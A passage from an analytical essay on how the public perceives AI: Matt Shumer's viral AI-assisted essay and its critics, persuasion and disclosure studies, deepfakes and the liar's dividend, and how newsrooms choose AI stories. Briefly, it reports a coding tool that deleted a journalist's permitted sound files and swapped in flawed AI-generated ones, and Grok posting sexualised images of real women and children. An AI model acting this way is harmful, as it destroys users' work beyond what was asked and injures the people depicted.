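*Fortune* magazine republished a shortened version of the essay the next day. That version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), compares the moment to February 2020, when few people expected Covid to change their lives. Shumer writes that he is no longer needed for the technical work of his job, because he can describe an app to AI in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and return to a finished product that is usually perfect. He expects the same in law, finance, medicine, accounting and other fields, and cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He advises readers to pay for a good model, practise with it for an hour a day and build up savings. Job loss is an immediate harm, but Shumer describes it on the scale of a catastrophe.

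According to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a newsletter article by a teacher of business executives, Shumer's longer original went further, extending the trend in METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete to forecast days of independent work within a year, weeks within two years and months within three. *Fortune* also published a softer forecast than the one on X. Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, quotes the original passage, in which Shumer writes that the people building these systems say one to five years, that some say less, and that he thinks "less" is more likely. The republished passage ends with "more disruption, and soon".

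All reports of the essay's reach rely on X's view counter. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning* reported 33 million views and 53,000 likes early on, or about one like for every 620 views. On 12 February Kahn gave 55 million views, while an interviewer gave 73 million and warned that X's figures were not always reliable. A week later Olson (2026), in *The AI panic ignores something important*, put the total above 80 million. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, so nobody knows how many people read all 5,000 words. Fortune (2026) reported that, by the same kind of count, a resignation thread by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon passed 100 million views within days in September 2026.

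In the *Fortune* version, Shumer thanks three people for reading drafts and does not mention AI. Readers on X soon accused him of having a model write the essay, and he confirmed part of this in an interview with Daily Intelligencer, which appears in QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026). He had given the model articles he admired, told it where he agreed and disagreed, and asked it to interview him with dozens of questions. He spent over an hour answering the first round, then repeated the process until he had a large dossier of his views. He also used the model to edit and to try out phrasings. He denied that the essay was entirely AI-written or that he had simply asked for an article.

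If this account is accurate, the opinions are Shumer's. But it is unclear how many of the sentences he wrote, and therefore whether the essay counts as AI-generated content.

### The factual criticisms

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science and a long-standing sceptic of language models, published the sharpest reply, *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. METR's best-known figure is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, and Marcus complained that Shumer had left out the "half the time". He also pointed out that the tasks come from software work. The success rate matters to anyone wondering whether a machine can do their job. If a project needs five such tasks in a row to succeed, and failures are independent, a model that succeeds half the time on each task finishes the project about 3 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent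 reliability, which METR also measures, it finishes about 33 per cent of the time.

The trend has continued, however. Marcus wrote of five-hour tasks in February, and in May METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours at the same 50 per cent success rate, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Shumer's extrapolation about task length therefore looks better now than when he published it. The reliability objection still applies, because the newer estimate is also based on a 50 per cent success rate.

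Marcus also objected that Shumer gave no data for his claim that the latest systems write complex apps without errors. He cited the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Anthropic's coding tool sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted sound files that she had permission to use and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were all subtly wrong. Marcus conceded that, after changes in recent months, users could leave the newest systems to work alone more often. He thought this made them more dangerous, because people stop checking.

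Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor, has predicted that AI will transform knowledge work by 2029, but he doubts that progress in software will carry over so easily to other professions. Bad code often fails to run, and programmers can write automatic tests for much of the rest, so a model can check and correct its own work. "There are no compilers for law," he writes. He also cites GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks on which models had matched human experts. The experts agreed with one another on only about 71 per cent of their assessments, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them on 66 per cent. Kahn concludes that an automatic check might be wrong a third of the time. That does not follow, because two competent lawyers can disagree about which of two drafts is better without either being wrong, and the grader agreed with the experts nearly as often as they agreed with one another.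 But he is right that a model has more trouble finding its own mistakes without a clear standard of success.

Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, counted 4,783 words in Shumer's piece and found no quantifiable evidence that AI would soon put millions of professionals out of work. She cited the Yale Budget Lab, which had found no discernible disruption of the broader labour market, and a randomised METR trial from 2025 in which experienced developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools. The trial predates the models that impressed Shumer, so it can't refute what he says about them, but it casts more doubt on his method. His main evidence is his impression of his own work, and Marcus notes that coders in METR's research sometimes believed they were faster when they had become slower.

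Olson also wrote that the essay appeared during a market panic. Software shares had fallen sharply some days before Shumer posted, after Anthropic released new tools for office work. In the *Fortune* version, Shumer cites the fall, which he puts at $1 trillion in a week, as a sign of how serious things are, so his warning used investors' alarm as a reason for others to be alarmed.

Other critics objected more to the tone than to the facts. Chilson and Frazier (2026) argue in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing Matt Shumer got right* that opening an essay with a pandemic that killed millions will cause fear, whatever the writer intends. Both hold positions at the Abundance Institute and want laws that limit restrictions on AI, so they have their own reasons to prefer a cheerful message.

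### Does AI authorship discredit the warning or prove it?

Jeffrey Bilbro, who edits the magazine Front Porch Republic, called the essay "AI-generated word salad" by someone with a vested interest in hype. But Megan McArdle of the *Washington Post* argued that if word salad could convince so many people that AI would be hugely disruptive, they should think disruption more likely. Shumer made a similar point to his interviewer, saying that a text written with AI's help that got millions of views was "clearly good enough".

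Bilbro objects to both the AI authorship and Shumer's commercial interest, but Shumer would have the same interest if he had written every word himself. The factual criticisms also apply regardless of who wrote the text, since it omits METR's 50 per cent threshold.

AI authorship matters more where the essay reports Shumer's own experience. A reader who believes that his app was "usually perfect" is trusting that he saw this and chose words that fit what he saw. A model that polishes prose can turn "it mostly worked" into something stronger, and an author in a hurry may let the change stand. There is no evidence that this happened here, but readers could not rule it out. Publishing the dossier and the prompts would have helped, as publishing the full transcript of Roose's conversation with Sydney did. Readers have to take much of the essay on trust, so Bilbro's objection has some force, but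 it applies only to the parts that rest on Shumer's word.

McArdle's argument relies on the principle that an event should raise someone's confidence in a theory only if the event is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Suppose a reader gives Shumer's forecast a 25 per cent chance of being right. She also thinks a gripping AI-assisted essay would eventually go viral with 90 per cent probability if he is right, and with 80 per cent probability if AI is merely a good editor. Once the essay goes viral, her estimate should rise from 25 to about 27 per cent. The shift is small because a world with good editing software and many anxious people would also produce viral AI-assisted essays.

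The essay's view count also doesn't show that it convinced anyone, because some people shared it to mock it. Other AI-assisted essays published that week attracted hardly any readers, and that isn't evidence that AI is useless.

The way Shumer wrote the essay also fits poorly with its thesis. He says he can describe an app and walk away, but for the essay he chose the source material, answered questions for hours or close to it, decided what he believed and asked three people to read drafts. Marcus quotes a friend who wondered why Shumer hadn't asked an AI to review the drafts, or to write the piece. AI had helped with the writing, so the friend was partly wrong, but the reviewers were human. This looks like one person working with a good tool, which fits Kahn's forecast (AI as an assistant in most office work) at least as well as Shumer's.

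### How well AI persuades

Experiments can test whether machine-written text changes minds, which view counts can't show. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result is more impressive because donating costs money, unlike ticking a box on an attitude scale. The study also compares AI with skilled humans, whereas most persuasion experiments compare a message with no message and so give little evidence of whether a machine's version is better than a person's.

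*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tested something closer to a personal warning. Its system asks a participant about her life and uses the answers to open a story in which a policy risk has come true for her. She continues the story, and whenever she pauses, a language model suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore. AI risk was not among the topics. One experiment, with 1,007 people, concerned cuts to US science funding, and participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist's appointment. The other, with 894 people, concerned a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts everyday life.

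In each experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group co-wrote its story for six or seven minutes. The second read an expert-written story on the same topic. The third used the same writing system as the first for an unrelated story, about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours. The researchers measured psychological closeness, which is how near and relevant a risk feels, and support for policies against it. The table gives the first group's advantage in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary between people.

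| | Science funding | Satellite attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading the expert's story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated co-writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with reading the expert's story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated co-writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.54 puts the average co-writer above about 71 per cent of the people who read the expert's story, and an advantage of 0.16 puts the average co-writer above about 56 per cent. Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but policy support rose much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firmer views on science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years, and political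 ideology explained 3.9 per cent of the variation in attitudes to science funding, compared with 0.7 per cent for satellites. They did not vary how firm people's views were, so other differences between the experiments could also explain the gap.

The experiments don't show that machine-written prose is especially moving. Participants accepted only 4,068 of the 23,496 suggestions, and those who accepted more did not feel closer to the issue or become more supportive. The model mostly added physical detail, while participants supplied the first-person voice and the emotion. Much of the effect may come from imagining one's own life going wrong, but the researchers did not test the personalisation, the opening and the suggestions separately.

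The most common complaint about the satellite stories was that they were implausible (29 of 78 substantive negative comments). One participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Readers would presumably raise this objection more often about a story of human extinction. But the system is open-source, and anyone can give it a different scenario by describing one in a plain text file. A campaigner could have volunteers write about the day an AI system took over their town, without the notice that the researchers gave participants beforehand. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the tool could make invented risks feel personal too.

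Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, studied a more ordinary situation, online search. In April 2025 they showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results on one of four health topics: raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Participants with the same topic saw the same 12 results, four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, written by the model GPT-4o, that stressed either the benefits or the harms. The summary selected information from the results on the page and added none.

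That was enough to change attitudes. On a six-point scale, benefit summaries raised people's opinion of the product or practice by 0.38 points compared with no summary, and harm summaries lowered it by 0.40. Harm summaries also shifted intentions by 0.35 points and policy support by 0.34, both towards the summary's position. The corresponding shifts for benefit summaries, 0.15 and 0.06, were not significant. However, when Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of summary directly, they found no significant difference for any outcome. Participants rated the harm summaries as more useful, but not as more trustworthy.

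### What readers do when they learn that AI was involved

Persuasive text may lose some of its power if readers learn how it was written. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 people in Japan to read four short texts each and rate the supposed author of each one. The researchers then told the readers that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, highlighted the sentences concerned and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, with light human proofreading, so the quality of the writing could not explain why readers reacted differently to different percentages.

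The analysis covered 990 evaluations. The higher AI's disclosed share of the writing, the lower readers rated the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and the less they wanted further contact. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring and likability fell most for personal messages, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in hospital. Perceived competence fell less for persuasive texts, such as a campaign speech, than for factual ones, such as an encyclopaedia entry. Readers who knew more about AI were more forgiving.

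Readers' comments depended heavily on the notice. Readers called passages mechanical or cold after learning that AI had written them. Others were falsely told that a human had written every word, and one of them praised the author as intelligent, capable and sincere. Readers found the use of AI acceptable in 183 comments, the largest group, mostly where the disclosed share was below half. The largest group of negative comments, 144, concerned the author's credibility and expertise, and some readers wondered whether the author had checked anything.

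Shumer's essay falls between two of these kinds of writing. It is persuasive, but he presented it as an honest talk with the people he cares about, and he told his interviewer that he had first written it for his parents. If the Japanese results hold for American readers, this personal framing would have made the disclosure more damaging than it would have been for a policy report. Still, the essay's view count on X kept rising after the accusations began and after he confirmed them, though the argument over them may be part of the reason.

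### What carries over to warnings about AI

The persuasion experiments measured something different from the disclosure experiment. Xu and colleagues asked people about raw milk, while Nakano and colleagues asked about the author. A reader can think less of an author and still believe what the author wrote. The search summaries were labeled "AI Overview", and participants in the co-writing experiments knew a machine was making the suggestions, yet both groups changed their views. So disclosure doesn't stop AI text from persuading people. Disclosure probably matters more when a human asks readers to take his word for something, as Shumer did, because the summaries had no human author to distrust.

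None of these three groups tested warnings about AI, or whether people stop believing a warning when they learn that AI wrote it. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same warning about AI, telling some people before they read it that a model had written it, telling others afterwards and telling the rest nothing, and then asking everyone how likely the danger is. The closest existing test is Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiment, but none of its participants read human-written versions, so it can't show what ChatGPT's rewriting added.

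The effects probably run in the same direction for warnings about AI, since people responded to machine-made messages about milk, satellites and research grants, but the size of the effects does not carry over. Measured against the expert's story, the same writing system moved policy support more than three times as much for satellites as for science funding. AI resembles science funding in that the news covers it constantly, but most people probably have no settled position on, say, licences for large models. A co-written story might also make extinction feel nearer to Anna, the invented nurse who finds it terrible but very unlikely, without changing her estimate of its probability.

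The credibility penalty is hard to transfer to warnings about AI because, unlike in a thank-you letter, the author's use of AI is a small piece of evidence about the subject. Some of Nakano's readers were impressed by how well the machine wrote, and such readers may find a warning about lost jobs more credible because AI helped to write it. AI's help adds much less credibility to a warning that humans will lose control, since good prose is little evidence of whether a system would resist being switched off.

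In the search experiment, harm summaries had a stronger effect on the intentions and policy views of people who trusted AI more. If this holds when the topic is AI itself, a chatbot's warning about AI would most influence the people who are least afraid of it. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' co-writing experiments, however, people's opinion of AI made no measurable difference to the result.

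## Deepfakes and mass-produced synthetic media as everyday evidence

Few people read system cards or long essays about AI, but many have seen a deepfake of a politician or a photograph that turned out to be fake. Such synthetic media (AI-generated images, audio and video) give them concrete examples to judge AI by. People tend to estimate how common or dangerous something is by how easily examples come to mind. If a pollster asks Anna, the invented nurse, how dangerous AI is, she may base her answer on a fake video of a doctor selling vitamins, since humans have never lost control of the future and she has no such case to remember.

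*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) calls such cases exemplars, which people refer to when they have little direct experience or evidence. An older exemplar is Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy whose work for the Brexit and Trump campaigns became shorthand for data-driven manipulation. Exemplars can be a poor guide to larger questions. A fake video shows that software can imitate a person and that somebody wanted it to, but it is weak evidence about whether a future system would resist human control.

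### Three cases

On 22 May 2023 an image of black smoke beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter, helped by accounts that had paid for a verification badge. The picture was probably AI-generated, and the local fire department soon confirmed that there had been no explosion. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) cites a headline from the financial site TheStreet that put the resulting loss in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at $500 billion. That figure looks several times too high. Press reports at the time described a dip of about 0.3 per cent that reversed within minutes, or about $100 billion for an index then worth roughly $35 trillion. Most people who remember the image probably first saw it in a news report that called it a fake.

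Around the turn of 2026, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared nearly undressed. Grok posted many of the results publicly. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations of X, and the company restricted the image tool. These pictures could do harm even if nobody believed they were real. Unlike a single fake photograph, the episode is also evidence of how a company manages its product.

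The third case is a campaign video published in October 2025 by the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators. In it, an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, says that every day of the government shutdown "gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to a news outlet, but no footage of him saying them existed. A small label disclosed the use of AI. More than two dozen US states have laws on political deepfakes, and The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) notes that most require only such disclosure.

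Campaigns also risk little voter support when they use AI deceptively. In an experiment with 4,451 Americans, Jungherr and colleagues told some participants that the Democrats or the Republicans had done so. This did not significantly lower the party's favourability among its supporters or its opponents.

Anonymous producers work on a larger scale. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) found that the two most common narratives in its entries about politicians both impersonated Keir Starmer. In one, the fake Starmer announced unpopular charges, such as a tax on Christmas decorations. In the other, he restricted personal freedoms, for example by banning hot drinks in public. The videos were nearly identical in structure, which suggests an organised or copycat operation, and they seemed aimed at people who already distrusted the government. The study could not measure whether the videos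 changed anyone's attitudes.

### Seeing a fake

People are bad at recognising synthetic media. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a large study across several countries in which participants often performed at or below chance with images, audio and text. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested people separately on images of everyday scenes and of subjects important to news, such as war, disasters and politics. Participants recognised about 80 per cent of the real images in both categories, but only 58 per cent of the AI-generated everyday scenes and 40 per cent of the AI-generated images on news subjects.

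Knowing the person on screen doesn't seem to help viewers spot a deepfake. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), viewers correctly judged only 23 per cent of the harder fakes of familiar people, and neither their brain activity nor their eye movements reliably distinguished real from fake. But they rejected 28 per cent of genuine clips of people they knew less well, compared with 10 per cent for familiar people.

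People can fail to spot a fake without being persuaded by it. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two survey experiments with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. Deepfakes made people think worse of the politician they targeted about as much as other fake news and ordinary attack advertisements did. People doubted a scandal more when it reflected badly on their own party, whatever the evidence. The 2024 paper *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality* cites a separate experiment in which viewers were slightly more likely to believe a deepfake than a text describing similar misinformation. Video therefore seems at most slightly more convincing than other formats.

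These comparisons used 2020 technology, and quality probably matters. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports that visible and audible glitches in a deepfake's face or voice made the video's message less credible. As these glitches disappear, viewers lose a reason to doubt the video, so experiments with clumsy fakes may underestimate the effect of better ones.

A fake can also do damage without deceiving anyone, as a political cartoon can. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands, each run in three waves, in which radical right-wing deepfakes harmed the politicians they depicted even when viewers realised that the videos were fake. The researchers had used voice actors and left minor visual glitches in the videos. Because recognising a deepfake doesn't always prevent the harm, a test of whether people can spot one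 measures only part of its effect.

### Hearing about fakes

Far more people hear about a notorious fake than are fooled by it, and hearing about it has its own effects. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports the best-known experiments on this. In 2020 the researchers filmed an actor playing a fictional politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils against cancer before conventional medicine, and they made a deepfake of the same speech. Half of the 1,396 participants saw the real video and half saw the fake. Half of each group also read a warning above the clip that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which could convincingly show people saying things they had never said.

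Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.50 points for the fake video and by 0.73 points for the real one. These increases were not statistically different, so the warning made people more suspicious without making them better at telling real from fake.

The second experiment used a real politician, Mitt Romney, a Republican who had promised in a 2002 debate to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, which is unusual for his party. Ternovski and colleagues showed the genuine clip to 1,925 people who knew that he was a Republican. The warning raised the share who thought it was a deepfake from 24.2 per cent to 34.6 per cent. It also lowered by 14.1 percentage points the share who correctly said that Romney had at some point supported access to abortion.

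The harm from such a warning depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a viewer sees 100 political clips, five of them fake, and a warning makes her 10 percentage points more likely to reject each clip. On average, she will reject 0.5 more fake clips and 9.5 more genuine ones. General suspicion does more good than harm only when fakes are about as common as real footage, or when believing a fake is much worse than doubting a real clip.

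The experiment has three important limits. It used a convenience sample, the warning stood directly above the video, and participants answered minutes later. In real life, months may pass between reading an article about deepfakes and seeing a politician's speech, and people may read dozens of such articles. In March 2021 Ternovski and colleagues searched five popular US news sites and found about 11,700 articles on deepfakes, 62.5 per cent of which contained words such as "threat" or "danger".

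*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) measured effects over a longer period. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper that collaborated on the study, took one of two short quizzes. One group had to pick the AI-generated picture in each of three pairs, while the control group had to name the countries where real pictures had been taken. The AI quiz was deliberately hard, and participants got 28 per cent of the answers right, against 88 per cent in the control group.

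Concern about misinformation rose by 0.31 standard deviations. Trust in news outlets and platforms, including the *Süddeutsche*, fell by only 0.05 standard deviations according to the slides of July 2026, or 0.1 according to the earlier working paper. Yet daily visits to the newspaper's website rose by 2.5 per cent over the next three days relative to the control group, and after five months about a third fewer subscribers had cancelled. The researchers argue that when all information becomes less reliable, a source that can still check pictures becomes more valuable relative to the alternatives, even if readers trust it slightly less.

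About 94 per cent of these people already subscribed to a quality newspaper, so the result may not hold for people who get all their news from TikTok. The rise in concern may also have been short-lived. A survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no difference in concern between those who had taken the AI quiz and those who had not (−0.02 standard deviations, P = 0.77). But the survey used a different sample, so it can't show how any one person's concern changed.

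Some kinds of information help people tell real media from fake instead of only making them more suspicious. In *Bridging the Gap*, seeing a few examples raised people's accuracy from 42 to 56 per cent on AI-generated images and from 78 to 82 per cent on real ones. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that text-based information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. Ternovski and colleagues had cautioned that their result applied to alarmist messages of the kind common in the press. The findings probably differ because the information people received was different. Practice with examples may teach people which media to doubt, whereas a warning that anything might be fake only gives them a general reason for doubt.

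### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that dishonest people get from the existence of fakes. Someone embarrassed by a genuine recording can say it is fake, and the more common people think fakes are, the more plausible this sounds. False accusations of fakery can also hurt innocent people. Police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making deepfakes of high-school cheerleaders vaping to get them thrown off their squad. Forensic experts later found no evidence that the video had been manipulated, and the officer admitted he had relied on his "naked eye".

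*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as an inference, so it can be calculated. For a given recording, the dividend is one minus the probability that the recording is genuine, given what the audience knows. The paper also shows how the dividend would change if cameras attached digital signatures to prove where recordings came from. As an invented example, take 100 damaging recordings that look equally convincing, of which 70 are genuine and 30 are fake, and suppose that cameras sign 80 per cent of the genuine ones.

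| | Genuine | Fake | Liar's dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recordings are signed | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Signed recordings, after signing begins | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| Unsigned recordings, after signing begins | 14 | 30 | 68% |

Signing protects signed recordings but makes unsigned ones much easier to deny. A politician filmed by a broadcaster that signs its footage could no longer claim the recording was fake, but that claim would be more believable than before if a waiter had filmed the same scene on an old phone that can't sign recordings.

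Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured the effect of politicians dismissing real scandals as misinformation. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in the other, the politician told supporters that opponents were behind the story.

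When people had only read about the scandal, the two responses raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first experiment, the share of opponents fell from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even members of the other party became more favourable. When people had watched the scandal on video, the responses failed in three of four tests, all except the appeal to supporters in November 2022.

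Schiff and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for that exception, but their data can't show which is right. People had become more familiar with deepfakes, and the share who had never heard of them fell from 22 to 8 per cent between the two video experiments. The later experiment also followed an election, when party loyalty runs high. Finally, the two samples may have contained different kinds of people. If familiarity is the cause, the finding that video is hard to deny may already be out of date, because realistic video generators reached the public only after these experiments.

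The liar's dividend may also be smaller than its name suggests. Calling a story misinformation won more support than apologising did, by 0.10 standard deviations, but its advantage over a plain denial (0.06) was not significant. Much of the apparent benefit from AI may therefore come from lying, which politicians could always do. Claims of misinformation also did not lower people's trust in the media compared with silence, though a single claim is a weak test of that.

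### Are fears of AI misinformation overblown?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation are overblown. They addressed in turn the three things that AI is supposed to increase, which are the quantity, quality and personalization of misinformation.

Simon and colleagues argue that more misinformation matters only if people want more than they can find or producers can't make enough, and that neither is the case. False stories were already cheap to produce and plentiful, the average internet user consumes very few of them, and most consumption is concentrated in a small, very active group that tends to distrust institutions. Attention is also limited, so new falsehoods mostly compete with old ones.

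The fake Starmer videos partly support this, since they seemed to target people who already distrusted the government, but they fit less well with the claim that production was already cheap. In 2020, Ternovski and colleagues had to film an actor twice and train a model for 65,000 rounds to make one face-swapped clip, while the Starmer videos' producers could reuse a template. Nobody has shown that the larger supply changed many minds.

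The second argument concerns quality. Producers of misinformation could already make it look better with software such as Photoshop, but often didn't. Most people get their news from a few mainstream sources and would never see the improved misinformation. AI can also improve reliable journalism, which is so much more common that misinformation would have to gain 20 to 100 times as much appeal as journalism does to shift the balance in its favor.

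The autumn 2020 experiments fit this argument, because more elaborate fakes deceived people no more than plain ones. The American and Dutch experiments are a better reply to it than any detection test, because they found that fakes harmed reputations without deceiving people. A fake that works like an insult can do harm even if mainstream readers don't mistake it for news, although somebody still has to see it. The Schumer video is harder to reconcile with the argument because it came from a major party's campaign committee, not the fringe.

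Simon and colleagues say the liar's dividend depends less on technology than on partisanship and existing trust in the politician. Calling real evidence fake has only a weak advantage over plain denial, which fits their view that technology matters less. But Schiff and colleagues found gains among independents and opponents too, so partisanship can't be the whole explanation.

The third argument is that personalised misinformation won't persuade many people either. Reaching people costs more than writing the messages, targeted political advertising has small effects, and language models knew nothing about the individual user. The last point has held up least well, because the co-writing system that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested in 2026 asked participants about their lives, and participants' support for policies against satellite attacks rose. In 2023, Simon and colleagues also set aside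 chatbots that build relationships with people before misleading them as entirely speculative. The cost of reaching people is still a strong point, because propagandists have to attract the attention that researchers pay participants to give.

They explicitly leave out a fourth worry, that AI misleads people by accident, in part because they expected publishers to control their own use of AI. Such controls failed when Ars Technica published an article with fabricated quotations, but worked when it withdrew the article. They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media.

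Simon and Altay restated the position in 2025, after a year full of elections, in *Don't Panic Yet*. It cites a survey in eight countries in which 84 per cent of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Simon and colleagues had explained such figures by arguing that people overestimate how gullible others are. British data complicate this explanation, because many people also seem to doubt themselves. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) reports that about 90 per cent of respondents were concerned about deepfakes, but only 17 per cent felt confident that they could spot one, and 66 per cent were unsure.

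I think the sceptics are right that nobody has shown a large effect of synthetic media on what voters believe, and that headlines have often assumed one. Their argument concerns only false beliefs, though its title may suggest a broader claim. The women in the Grok images were harmed whatever viewers believed. Simon and colleagues themselves warn that exaggerated fear of misinformation can overshadow non-consensual pornography, identity theft and scams.

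### Worry about AI or distrust of media?

If people use fakes as evidence about AI, encountering fakes should make them more worried about AI in general. None of the experiments above tests this directly. Most measure whether people believe a video, what they think of the politician in it, or whether they trust the news. Campante and colleagues come closer by measuring concern, but they asked how problematic it is that people can easily create realistic disinformation. A reader could answer "extremely problematic" without worrying about AI in medicine or machines taking over.

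The closest test is another experiment by Jungherr and colleagues, with 1,985 Americans in June 2024. One group learned about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns, a second about its use in running a campaign, a third about its use in contacting voters, and a control group learned nothing. Learning about the deceptive uses made people more supportive of strict AI regulation, including a ban on AI development. The effect spilled over beyond campaigns, since such a ban would cover far more than faked campaign videos. But participants heard about deception instead of seeing it, and the experiment measured their policy preferences, which may reflect anger at politicians as much as fear of the technology.

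Distrust of one AI text can also spread to AI text in general. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people who read a misleading AI-written article. Warning them beforehand lowered their general trust in information from AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning, while correcting the specific falsehood afterwards did. So people can become warier of AI as a source without becoming harder to mislead. This wariness is again different from fear of a catastrophe.

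Surveys can't easily measure how much synthetic media people see by asking them. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, used simulated respondents to look for flaws in questionnaires, including one that asked how often people had come across AI-generated content in the past month. Simulated respondents who knew little about AI answered "rarely" because they assumed they would miss it, while those who knew more answered "often" because they assumed they would notice it. If real people reason the same way, a link between reported exposure and worry might only reflect a difference in worry between people who know more about AI and people who know less.

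A better test would give people a feed for several weeks, with synthetic images in one version and genuine ones in the other, and tell only half of each group which images were synthetic. Researchers would then ask participants separately about trust in news, fraud, job loss and extinction. The effects might well differ across these questions. In Hoes and Gilardi's surveys, answers about immediate harms and existential dangers formed separate groups, so a feed full of fakes could make someone more afraid of fraud without making them more afraid of extinction.

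## Which AI stories newsrooms choose and how they frame them

Newsrooms have many more possible AI stories than they can run. Besides deepfakes and chatbot transcripts, there are lawsuits, layoffs, research papers and resignations. Editors choose among them partly by news values, the qualities that make an event seem worth reporting. For AI, the important ones are conflict, novelty, negativity and the involvement of prominent people. Research on how editors select news, which *Manufacturing Pessimism* summarises, has long found that very negative, large or unexpected events move up the running order and onto front pages. Good news often seems less newsworthy to journalists because bad news attracts more readers, according to *How should we approach negative news in the media?*

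### A lab chief and a benefits algorithm

An editor might hear two stories on the same morning: the head of a leading AI company has said AI may wipe out humanity, and a reporter has evidence that a city's software wrongly flags single mothers for suspected benefit fraud.

| | Lab chief predicts extinction | Benefits software is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The chief against rivals, politicians and his own business | Claimants against an agency that says it followed the rules |
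| Novelty | A manufacturer says his product could kill everyone | Readers have heard of unfair software before |
| Negativity | Everybody might die | Some families have lost income |
| Prominent people | The chief, and anyone famous who replies | Nobody outside the city |

The harm in the benefits story has already happened, an advantage that isn't shown in the table and counts for little under news values. The extinction story also rates as newer under those values than it is, since people have been making such predictions for years and often only the speaker is new.

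The prediction also takes less time to report than the benefits story. A reporter can write it up in an hour from a post or an interview, while the benefits story may take months of requesting documents, analyzing data and talking with families who are afraid to give their names. Follow-up stories on the prediction are easier too, because any politician can say whether they fear extinction, while hardly anyone has an opinion on the error rate of one city's software.

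A story about welfare benefits can still attract heavy coverage. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) cites it as a case in which investigative journalists brought a problem to light. But by the time the story spread abroad, it involved ministers, a parliamentary fight and a fallen government, so it did well on every row of the table.

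### What a negative word is worth

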